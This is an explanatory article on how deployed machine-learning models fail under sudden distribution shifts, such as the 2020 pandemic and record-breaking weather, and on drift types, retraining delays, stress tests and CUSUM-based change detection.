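# Keeping AI systems reliable under sudden change: drift detection, rapid retraining and continual adaptation

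## What a sudden change does to a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a computer program that derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. For instance, it can learn from old card payments with known outcomes to score new payments for fraud. Once a company deploys such a model, the rule usually stays fixed while the world changes. Researchers call any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives a distribution shift. Most shifts are small or slow. A shock is a large, sudden shift of a kind absent from the training data. After a shock, the software keeps producing scores and forecasts in the usual format and at the usual speed, even though many of them are wrong.

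The best-known examples date from the spring of 2020. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), published in MIT Technology Review that May, described how the covid-19 pandemic had disrupted the algorithms that manage stock, sell advertising and screen for fraud. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had been the mainstays of Amazon's top ten search terms. Heaven reported that at the end of February, products related to covid-19 filled all ten places in several countries in less than a week. A spike in bulk orders also broke the predictive inventory system of a company that supplies sauces and condiments to Indian retailers.

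Directors of analytics gave similar accounts in interviews for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*. Demand for clothing collapsed while demand for toilet paper jumped, and one manager said the company's automated forecasting models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". Lydia Hassell, who oversaw more than 100,000 demand-forecasting models at the clothing maker Hanesbrands, went from running their outlier reports once a month to running them weekly or more often.

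Instacart, whose shoppers collect groceries from stores for online customers, uses a model to predict whether an item will be on the shelf. According to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), a measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61% after mid-March and had recovered only to about 85% by early June. By then, the engineers had cut the training data from several weeks to ten days at most and were recomputing the predictions every hour instead of every three. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* describes the "found rate" as how often an item is on the shelf where it should be, so the fall reflects both emptier shelves and worse predictions.

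The pandemic barely affected some models. Featurespace sells software that detects card fraud, and its founder, David Excell, told Heaven that the pandemic had not hit it badly. Buying expensive goods and spending in new places raise suspicion, and customers had stopped doing both. Their spending was now "a contraction of their old habits". Engineers had to step in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. How badly the pandemic affected a model depended largely on which part of the data changed.

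### Three types of shift

Write x for what the model receives about a case (the amount of a payment, the shop, the hour) and y for the true outcome, or label (fraud or no fraud). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y) how often each outcome occurs. P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given an input, which is what a predictive model tries to estimate. P(x | y) describes the inputs typical of each outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) separates the types of shift by the factor that changes:

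- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A weather model trained on autumn data begins to receive winter data.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Influenza becomes five times as common, with the same symptoms as before.
- Concept drift: P(y | x) changes. A store that almost always had eggs on a Tuesday morning now usually has none.

The weather example comes from *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), which, like many papers, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y) and "real drift" for a change in P(y | x). *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(y | x). That narrower meaning is more useful here because the different types of drift do different damage.

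Covariate shift may do no harm. The correct output for each input stays the same, so a model that learned the whole range of inputs well keeps its accuracy. A model trained on very few winter days, however, has little basis for its predictions in winter. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues write in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* that the effect depends on the size of the change and on how well the model generalises. Featurespace's good fortune looks like an example, because spending shrank to patterns the model had already learned.

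Label shift changes the correct prediction for a given input. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), so when an outcome becomes more frequent, its correct probability for a given input rises too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pattern of payments occurs in 50% of frauds and 1% of honest transactions. If 1% of all transactions are fraudulent, a transaction with this pattern is fraudulent with probability 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. If fraud rises to 3% of transactions, that probability rises to about 61%, even though neither fraudsters nor honest customers behave differently. A model that still outputs 34% will let too much fraud through.

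With concept drift, the rule a model has learned is out of date, and more data from before the change cannot fix it. For example, Nozzle, a London consultancy for Amazon sellers, told Heaven that in 2020 the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an advertisement would buy. Fast delivery had been standard before, and a bidding algorithm that did not account for delivery time now misestimated the value of a click.

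Concept drift is also the hardest type to notice. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that covariate shift is visible in the inputs and label shift is partly visible in the class ratios, but a change in P(y | x) shows only in true outcomes. These outcomes take days or weeks to arrive in card fraud, and months or years in medicine. Real events also rarely involve only one type of change. Simonetto and colleagues observe that in many applications P(x) and P(y | x) change together and accuracy drops.

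### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as w = d_e − d_s, where d_s and d_e are the points in the stream of cases at which the drift starts and ends. A sudden drift has width zero, so one case comes from the old distribution and the next from the new. When the width is positive, the drift is gradual, and old and new cases mix while the new ones become more frequent. Khan and Sadaoui add recurring drift, in which an earlier pattern returns, as holiday shopping does every year.

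Treating a sudden change as instantaneous (width zero) is an idealisation. Amazon's search terms took about five days to turn over, which is sudden for a model retrained monthly but fairly slow for one updated hourly. Shocks can also overlap. Instacart was still repairing its models in June 2020 when the protests after the death of George Floyd changed which stores were open and what they had in stock. Instacart's later account lists floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula among the smaller crises that followed.

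Recurring change is easier to handle, since an old model may fit again. This happened to a small extent even in the pandemic, when one consumer-goods company interviewed by MIT Sloan Management Review began to deploy its hurricane models once its staff better understood the situation.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness means losing little when the change comes. Resilience means recovering quickly from whatever loss there is. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, proposed measures of both for AI agents that help operators relieve overloaded power lines. In a simulated grid they corrupted the readings that the agent received and left the grid itself alone. One of their robustness measures is the difference in total reward (the agent's score for running the grid well) with and without the corruption. For resilience they take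 the area between the two reward curves over time. Simplified to a single run, with R_u for the undisturbed reward and R_p for the disturbed one, the loss is

L = ∫ [R_u(t) − R_p(t)] dt

L depends on both the depth and the duration of the loss. A system that loses 20 points for two days and one that loses 2 points for twenty days both have an L of 40, so L alone cannot distinguish a fragile system that recovers fast from a sturdy one that stays slightly wrong for weeks. Telling them apart also requires a measure of depth or recovery time.

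Robustness and resilience do not always occur together. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that some teams of cooperating agents performed reliably under constant noise but could not recover from an unusual starting state, while others recovered well from bad starts but failed under lasting noise. Recovery is also a matter of judgement. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) defines it as a return to an acceptable level of performance, so someone has to decide whether, for example, Instacart's 85% was acceptable.

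*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, 2024) defines resilience more broadly for medicine, as an AI's ability to adapt and react, automatically or semi-automatically, to unprecedented, uncertain or undesired situations during both training and use. Adapting means changing what the model has learned in light of new information. Reacting means giving the person making the decision suitable information, such as a warning of high uncertainty.

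The article illustrates this with an emergency call about a 20-year-old student who is struggling to breathe. The triage software rates the case as not life-threatening, and the student dies of a blood clot in the lung. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, but nobody had entered this in the software. Sáez adds that in March 2020 the cause might have been a then-unknown effect of the coronavirus. A resilient system would flag the case as highly uncertain, request information about medicines, and treat the call as life-threatening if it got no answer. This response requires no knowledge of the new disease, so it could help on the first day of a pandemic, when a model cannot yet adapt because it has no outcomes to learn from.

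Much of Sáez's research agenda concerns this lag. Updating depends on newly labelled cases and is therefore "always one step behind the actual context". The agenda calls for continual learning (learning from a sequence of periods while keeping what earlier ones taught) that runs ahead of events, with methods that update a model before outcomes arrive and with records of past variation from which developers might forecast the next change. It also asks for:

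- parallel models whose combined predictions could support a clinician's decision;
- public patient-level datasets that include the date of each case, for benchmarking;
- standard records of when and why a system updated itself, since any change to a medical AI in use now requires human intervention and a conformity evaluation.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible, but lets their designers decide how. Sáez's article is a viewpoint and reports no experiments. Forecasting change from past variation, as Sáez hopes to do, seems best suited to seasonal changes and slow trends, because a true shock has no precedent in the records.

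### Two senses of sustainability

Staying resilient takes continual work. The literature uses "sustainability" to mean either keeping a model useful for years or limiting the energy and labour that this upkeep consumes. The two aims conflict, since every update that prolongs a model's useful life uses energy and labour. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, studied both aims in models that predict failures of disks and computing jobs, and found that retraining on recent data alone used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. Labour may be harder to save, because in some such systems engineers have to trace the root cause of a fault before anyone knows the correct label. Heaven noted that many of the companies in trouble in 2020 had bought machine-learning systems but lacked the staff to maintain them.

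### The recovery chain

To restore normal service after a sudden change, operators detect it, fall back on a cruder but safer decision method, obtain labels for cases from after the change, retrain the model on them, check the new version, and release it.

The fallbacks companies used in 2020 were simple. They put their forecasting models on hold and used moving averages or the previous day's shipments instead, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Banks without valid data for their credit models tightened their lending rules. JPMorgan Chase, for example, raised the credit score it required for a mortgage to 700 and the minimum down payment to 20%. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reported that sales of yoga pants and similar items rose 350% in a quarter at Stitch Fix, a clothing retailer where algorithms recommend items to human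 stylists, and that the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes with less help from the software. Instacart developed thresholds that determine which items customers can order, given the model's predictions, and staff can adjust these thresholds without retraining the model.

How long the rest of the chain takes depends heavily on how quickly labels arrive. Instacart's shoppers mark each item as found or not found while they shop, so labels arrive almost at once. At the bank BGL BNP Paribas, whose transaction system Simonetto and colleagues studied, labels typically take 10 days and deploying a new model takes another 28, mostly for quality assurance and manual validation. A model trained on day t can learn only from cases that arrived by day t − 10 and can be used only on cases that arrive from day t + 28 onwards, so every decision relies on training data at least 38 days old. Using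 about 1.1 million of the bank's transactions, the researchers found that evaluations that ignore these delays overstate how well drift detectors limit the damage by up to 39.86%.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a shock raises its error rate by 10 percentage points, adding 100 errors a day. The operators have no fallback. They take 3 days to detect the change, then 30 to obtain labels, then 1 to train a new version and 14 to check it, and they release it immediately. Over those 48 days, the model makes 4,800 extra errors.

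| Step | Days | Extra errors | Errors saved by halving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| Obtain labels | 30 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Train | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Check | 14 | 1,400 | 700 |

Halving the training time prevents 50 errors, about 1% of the total. A fallback that starts on the day of the alarm and removes half of the extra errors would reduce them from 4,500 to 2,250 over the remaining 45 days. That is a larger reduction than any in the table, and it requires no change to the model.

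All of this assumes an alarm after three days. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, an alarm that early can come only from the inputs. In pure concept drift the inputs look ordinary, so the operators have no reason to fall back until the first outcomes arrive, around day 30. By then the model has made 3,000 extra errors.

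## Preparing for events absent from the training data

Every step of the recovery chain happens after the change, but developers can also prepare beforehand. They can train a model that loses little accuracy when conditions change, or rehearse events that have not happened yet. Learning theory offers few guarantees for either approach.

### What theory can guarantee

The standard result is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It applies to models that sort cases into two classes. Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a model h on the old data and ε_T(h) for its error rate on the new data. Then

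ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

The developer can measure the first term, the error on old data, before release. D is a divergence between the old and new inputs. To compute it, take any two models of the type the developer is choosing from, and compare how often they disagree on old cases with how often they disagree on new ones. D is the largest such gap over all pairs:

D = sup | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

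Suppose two models give the same answers on every autumn day and different answers on 60% of winter days. Then D is at least 0.6, and no amount of autumn data can show which of the two to use in winter. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single model of this type can reach. The model that reaches it is the best joint model, h*.

To prove the bound, note that h is wrong on the new data only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*). By the definition of D, they disagree on new data at most D more often than on old data. On the old data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens in at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of cases. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

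In an invented example where the old error is 5% and λ is 2%, the new error is at most 17% if D is 0.1 and at most 97% if D is 0.9. The second bound is useless, since tossing a coin gives 50%. The model may still do well after a large shift, but the bound no longer guarantees it. In pure concept drift the inputs do not change, so D is zero and only λ reflects the damage. If the correct answer flips for 30% of cases, any single model is wrong about those cases in one period or the other, so λ is at least 30% however the developer trains. The developer cannot estimate either term before a shock, because D requires unlabelled inputs from after the shock and λ requires labels for them.

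*Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) derives a different limit for the systems that connect mobile phones to their network. Ordinary training chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over all situations. The paper proves that, whatever the loss function, the contribution to this average from situations that follow a rare disruption, such as a natural disaster, shrinks to zero in proportion to their probability. Suppose a disruption affects one time step in ten million, and total failure has a loss of 1,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary error. A system that fails every time adds only 0.0001 to its average loss, the same as one ordinary error in 10,000 steps, so preventing these failures barely lowers the loss that training minimises.

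Matthiesen and colleagues argue that giving rare events extra weight works only if those events are among the training examples, and that nobody can compute p for an event that nobody anticipates. They also consider it futile to invent synthetic examples of "unknown unknowns", so they regard learning during operation as the only viable statistical strategy. However, their proof does not rule out that what a model learned from ordinary cases may happen to carry over to an extraordinary one. Only experiments can show how often it does.

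### Training for stability over time

One family of methods looks for relationships that hold in every past period, since these may also hold in the next. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested five of these methods on the records of about 39,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Four hours after admission, a neural network had to predict death, a long stay, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and the need for invasive ventilation. One of the methods gives more weight to whichever period has the largest errors, and another aligns the mean and covariance of the network's internal representations across periods.

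The researchers trained on 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019. Some versions also received 100 to 1,500 unlabelled cases from the test period. None of the methods was reliably more robust than ordinary training on the same years; some models did slightly better and others slightly worse. Newer data helped more than these methods did. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 beat training on 2008–2010 by up to 0.049 in AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one), but still fell up to 0.071 short of training on 2017–2019.

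Performance fell most for sepsis prediction, where the model from 2008–2010 lost 0.090 in AUROC by 2017–2019. About 11 in every 100 patients develop sepsis, and the model missed one more of those 11 in the later period than it had in 2008–2010. That is serious for the patient, but it resulted from a decade of gradual change in one hospital, not from a shock. The methods may have failed because aligning the periods reduces the bound's divergence term without ensuring that one model fits both periods, so λ can stay the same or even grow.

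### Record-breaking weather as a test

Weather offers a clearer test of unprecedented events because outcomes arrive within days and researchers can check whether a value has occurred before. Physics-based models solve equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply when conditions break historical records. AI weather models instead learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a global reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model, so they still depend on physics. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that they also generally take their starting conditions from physics-based systems.

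Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data do not contain it. To create one artificially, the researchers removed every sample with a tropical sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) from the 1979–2015 training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly every Category 3 to 5 cyclone. For comparison, they trained versions on the full data and on data with an equal number of other samples removed at random. They then tested all versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

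The two comparison versions forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without the strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training set, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, a Category 5 storm, it predicted a moderate Category 3, and nothing in its output indicated an error. It scored about as well as the other versions on ordinary global weather, so a routine evaluation would have missed the problem.

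The researchers also trained versions with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean at a time. These did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. In the Western Pacific, the reduced version matched the full one on 3 of 13 storms. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures fall just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

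A real storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 followed the same pattern. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 by 100 km box around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the previous local maximum was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI model GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. Another AI model, FuXi, predicted the timing and place correctly, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

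The training data did contain storms of the same type with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers call learning from such storms translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker local ones. They found that inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influenced GraphCast's Dubai forecast, which supports translocation but doesn't prove it. Proof would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which they judged too expensive. GraphCast did poorly on storms with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, which are extreme even for the hemisphere as a whole.

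One cyclone type and one flood are a narrow basis for a general claim. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025; final version published in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*) examines heat, cold and wind records on all land outside Antarctica. A value counts as a record if it falls outside the 1979–2017 range for its cell of a global grid and calendar month. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many neighbouring cells counted the same event.

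Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models mostly had smaller errors over all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old maximum. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

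### Why the 2026 studies disagree

All the AI models in that comparison are deterministic, meaning that they output one value. Their training mostly minimises squared error, which makes the average of the possible outcomes the best forecast. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, the best forecast by this measure is 40°C, even with perfect knowledge of the odds. If the record is 41°C, that forecast never predicts a new record and is 2°C too low whenever one is set. HRES simulates a single course of the weather, so it can forecast 42°C.

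Scoring only the cases in which a record fell also distorts the results, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts records every day would score well on such a test, because false alarms do not count. Zhang and colleagues therefore added tests that count false alarms, and HRES still outperformed the AI models.

A fairer comparison uses whole probability distributions and scores every case. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score does this for extremes. For a forecast that gives probability F(z) to values up to z, an observed value y and a threshold t, it is

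∫ from t to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If a record occurs, the forecast loses points for having given too little probability to values that high. If none occurs, it loses points for any probability it had placed above the threshold.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) applied this score to the same three AI models and HRES. It first converted each model's single-value forecasts into distributions, using a statistical fit that assumes only that a higher forecast should mean a higher outcome. GraphCast and FuXi then carried the most information about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, the fit used the same 2020 data as the evaluation, so the scores show what ideal recalibration could extract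 from the forecasts, and a real forecaster would get somewhat less.

Two studies from October 2026 avoided the conversion by testing AI models that produce ensembles, sets of possible forecasts from which users can calculate probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI models improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% and 21%. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 or 0). Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, against 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9–16%, closing much of the gap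 in missed records, but it improved the Brier score by only 14%, so part of the AI models' advantage remained.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. They set thresholds k standard deviations beyond the record, using the year-to-year standard deviation of the local extreme for that month. For heat two days ahead, the AI systems' advantage over the physics-based ensemble on the threshold-weighted score rose from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at k = 2. The k = 2 range is based on only 28 cases in which the record was broken by that much, some probably from the same heat wave, and most of the gain came from cases in which it was not. On those 28 cases, the conventional score of WeatherNext 2, Google's AI ensemble, was 17.9% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. The advantage faded for wind.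 Ten days ahead at k = 2, two of the four systems were almost 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and the smallest system was worse on wind throughout.

The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the deterministic models on 2020 records. All three AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES two days ahead when measured against ERA5, but HRES was best when measured against ECMWF's operational analysis, from which it starts. The two October studies even disagree on whether the physics-based ensemble predicts too few heat records or too many. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis and found that heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the ensemble predicted. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 and found that the ensemble predicted heat records at k = 2 about eight times as often as they occurred.

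Results for cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues evaluated 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that qualified for comparison in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, for which the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference.

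| Study | AI forecast | Events | Cases scored | More accurate on extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single value | Heat, cold and wind records | Mainly those with a record | Physics |
| Biegert and colleagues | Single value, recalibrated | Temperature, wind, pressure and rain | All | AI in most settings |
| Wessel and colleagues | Ensemble | Heat records | All | AI |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Ensemble | Heat, cold and wind records | All | AI for temperature, mixed for wind |
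| Chalumeau and colleagues | Ensemble | Tropical cyclones | Observed storms | AI for location, physics for peak wind |

Some AI weather models can now forecast temperatures beyond local records. However, anyone who treats the raw output of a deterministic AI model as the expected severity of a record event will still tend to underestimate that severity. AI models also remain weak at forecasting extreme wind, a result that holds across different models and scoring rules.

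None of the 2026 comparisons repeats the cyclone experiment, in which the training data contained no comparable storm anywhere in the tropics. A record-breaking local event may have many precedents elsewhere, as *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also notes about Dubai. For events without any precedent, the best evidence is still the failure of FourCastNet, an older deterministic model. Whether a modern ensemble would do better is unknown. The practical lesson for other fields is to search widely for precedents before training. A retailer with no data on panic buying in one country may have some from a hurricane in another.

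### Synthetic extremes and stress tests

If an event has no precedent, developers can try to generate synthetic examples of it. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulations more promising for this than generative AI, because generative models had not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data. However, simulating rare events by brute force takes a lot of computation. For example, a reliable sample of once-in-a-millennium heat waves requires at least ten thousand simulated years.

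In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed by combining the two kinds of model. They started 400 runs of a simplified physics-based climate model and used a fast AI model to forecast, at regular intervals, where each run was heading. The algorithm copied the runs on course for a heat wave and stopped the others, while keeping track of the probabilities. The 400 runs reproduced the frequency of heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, with roughly a hundredth of the usual computation for the rarest events. The AI model was accurate enough to guide the simulation, but on its own it got the frequencies wrong even for events that recur every decade or so.

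In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for starting conditions that would lead a weather model to produce a chosen extreme storm. They began with the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and targeted a deep storm off the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. An optimiser adjusted the starting conditions in 1,000 small steps, with a penalty for large changes. The resulting storm turned west as Sandy had, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The method does not estimate how likely such a storm is, and none of 1,000 randomly perturbed forecasts came close to it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the hurricane's core.

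Some newer evidence favours generative models. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from a rainfall generator's training data. Given only the initial rainfall and a general "extreme storm" setting, the generator produced storms well inside the excluded range. Producing plausible storms is easier than forecasting a particular one, and the result does not show that training on generated storms improves forecasts.

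Developers can use synthetic events to train a model or to stress-test a finished one, checking its outputs, its warnings and the fallback. They should not use the same events for both, since a model that has trained on them will look better prepared than it is. A stress test is useful even when the scenario's probability is unknown, because an operator can still learn, for example, that the fallback fails in a Sandy-like storm.

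A developer without a simulator can copy the cyclone experiment by removing the largest past events from the training data, retraining, and seeing whether the model fails with or without warning. This can take a lot of computing time. Sun and colleagues trained 25 versions of FourCastNet, each taking about a week on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days in all. A demand-forecasting model that trains in minutes would need very little.

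How well this preparation works outside weather forecasting depends on the simulator. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere, so they can simulate storms that have never been observed. There are no comparable equations for how shoppers will behave in a pandemic. Matthiesen and colleagues' objection that a list of imagined disruptions leaves out those nobody thought of applies most strongly in such cases.

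### Combining robustness with adaptation

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US research agenda, asks for benchmarks that avoid relying on one assumed future. Each dataset would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. The model would then have to keep risk, the product of harm and probability, below a set tolerance for a whole range of scenario probabilities. With q(s) for the probability of scenario s and H(s) for the model's expected harm in it, one way to write the requirement is

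Σ q(s) H(s) ≤ tolerance, for every q in the range

This approach avoids having to know the probability of a shock, though someone still has to list the scenarios.

The agenda also warns that a single model robust enough for every scenario may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, so it calls for algorithms and theory that combine robustness with real-time adaptation, for example by mixing several models or switching between them. In an invented example, model A causes 1 unit of harm in an ordinary week and 50 in a shock week, while a cautious model B causes 8 in either. If average harm must not exceed 10 units a week, A is acceptable only if shocks make up no more than about 18% of weeks. B is always acceptable, but it does eight times as much harm as A in ordinary weeks. A system that runs A and switches to B in a shock causes 1 unit in ordinary weeks. During a shock, it causes harm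 at a rate of 50 units a week until it detects the shock and switches, then 8 a week.

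## Detecting a change quickly without too many false alarms

A system can switch to a cautious model or a simpler rule only after an alarm. The monitor that raises the alarm usually tracks one number per case. If labels arrive, this number can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Otherwise, it can be a score computed from the input alone, such as the entropy of a classifier's output probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many answers.

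After each case, the monitor either raises an alarm or moves on to the next case. A lower alarm threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms. Operators can limit false alarms by setting a minimum average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm, or by capping the probability that a false alarm ever occurs.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, goes back to a 1954 article by E. S. Page. It needs two probability distributions for the monitored number, P₀ before the change and P₁ after it. Each case x contributes its log-likelihood ratio, ln[P₁(x)/P₀(x)], which is positive if x is more probable after the change than before. CUSUM adds up these contributions and resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative:

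S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[P₁(x_t) / P₀(x_t)])

The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a model's error rate is 5% and the operators want to detect a rise to 15%. Each error adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 to the sum, and each correct prediction subtracts 0.11. At an error rate of 5%, the contributions average −0.05 per case, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 15%, they average +0.07, so the sum climbs. Without the reset, 10,000 stable cases would lower the sum to about −500, and after the change it would take over 7,000 cases to get back to zero.

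The threshold h controls how often false alarms occur. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^h on the average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm. A threshold of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 therefore guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases before a false alarm. In the example, nine errors in a row would reach this threshold.

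George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that the worst case combines the least favourable moment for the change with the least favourable data before it.

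The proof requires independent cases and exact knowledge of both distributions. Operators can estimate P₀ from past data, but they rarely know P₁ before a shock. If they design CUSUM to detect a rise to 15% and the error rate rises only to 7%, the sum falls by about 0.03 per case on average, and only a chance cluster of errors will set off the alarm. The sum climbs steadily only at error rates above about 9%. A version designed for 7% would detect both changes, but would take about twice as long to detect a jump to 15% as the version designed for it.

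### The limit on detection speed

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀)

cases, where γ is the average run length and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions:

D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(x) ln[P₁(x) / P₀(x)]

D is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change, the same 0.07 per case by which the sum climbed above. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as a matter of accumulating evidence. Each case after the change supplies D units on average, and keeping false alarms as rare as one in γ cases requires ln γ units before an alarm. For an error rate that moves from p to q,

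D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

| Change in error rate | D | Delay at one false alarm per 10,000 cases | Added delay if false alarms become ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 0.070 | 131 cases | 33 cases |
| 5% to 7% | 0.0038 | 2,450 cases | 610 cases |

The smaller jump is a fifth of the size but takes almost 19 times as long to detect, because for small changes D shrinks roughly with the square of the jump. Making false alarms rarer adds much less delay, since the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. CUSUM comes close to the limit. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* gives a further bound, by which CUSUM's worst-case average delay exceeds these figures by at most 37 cases for the large jump and 560 for the small one.

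The model in the earlier example makes 1,000 decisions a day, so it receives 131 cases in about three hours and 2,450 in two and a half days, but its labels take 30 days to arrive. For a large shock, a better detector would therefore save the operator at most a few hours out of a month. If experts could instead pick ten of each day's cases at random and establish their outcomes that same day, the jump to 15% would show after about 13 days.

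Signals that carry more information per case allow faster detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* combines 33 measurements of each token (a word or part of a word) a language model generates. It estimates a divergence of about 3.5 between the measurements before and after the model starts to make things up. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, the lower limit on detection delay would be under three tokens. The estimate assumes that the measurements are independent and follow bell curves.

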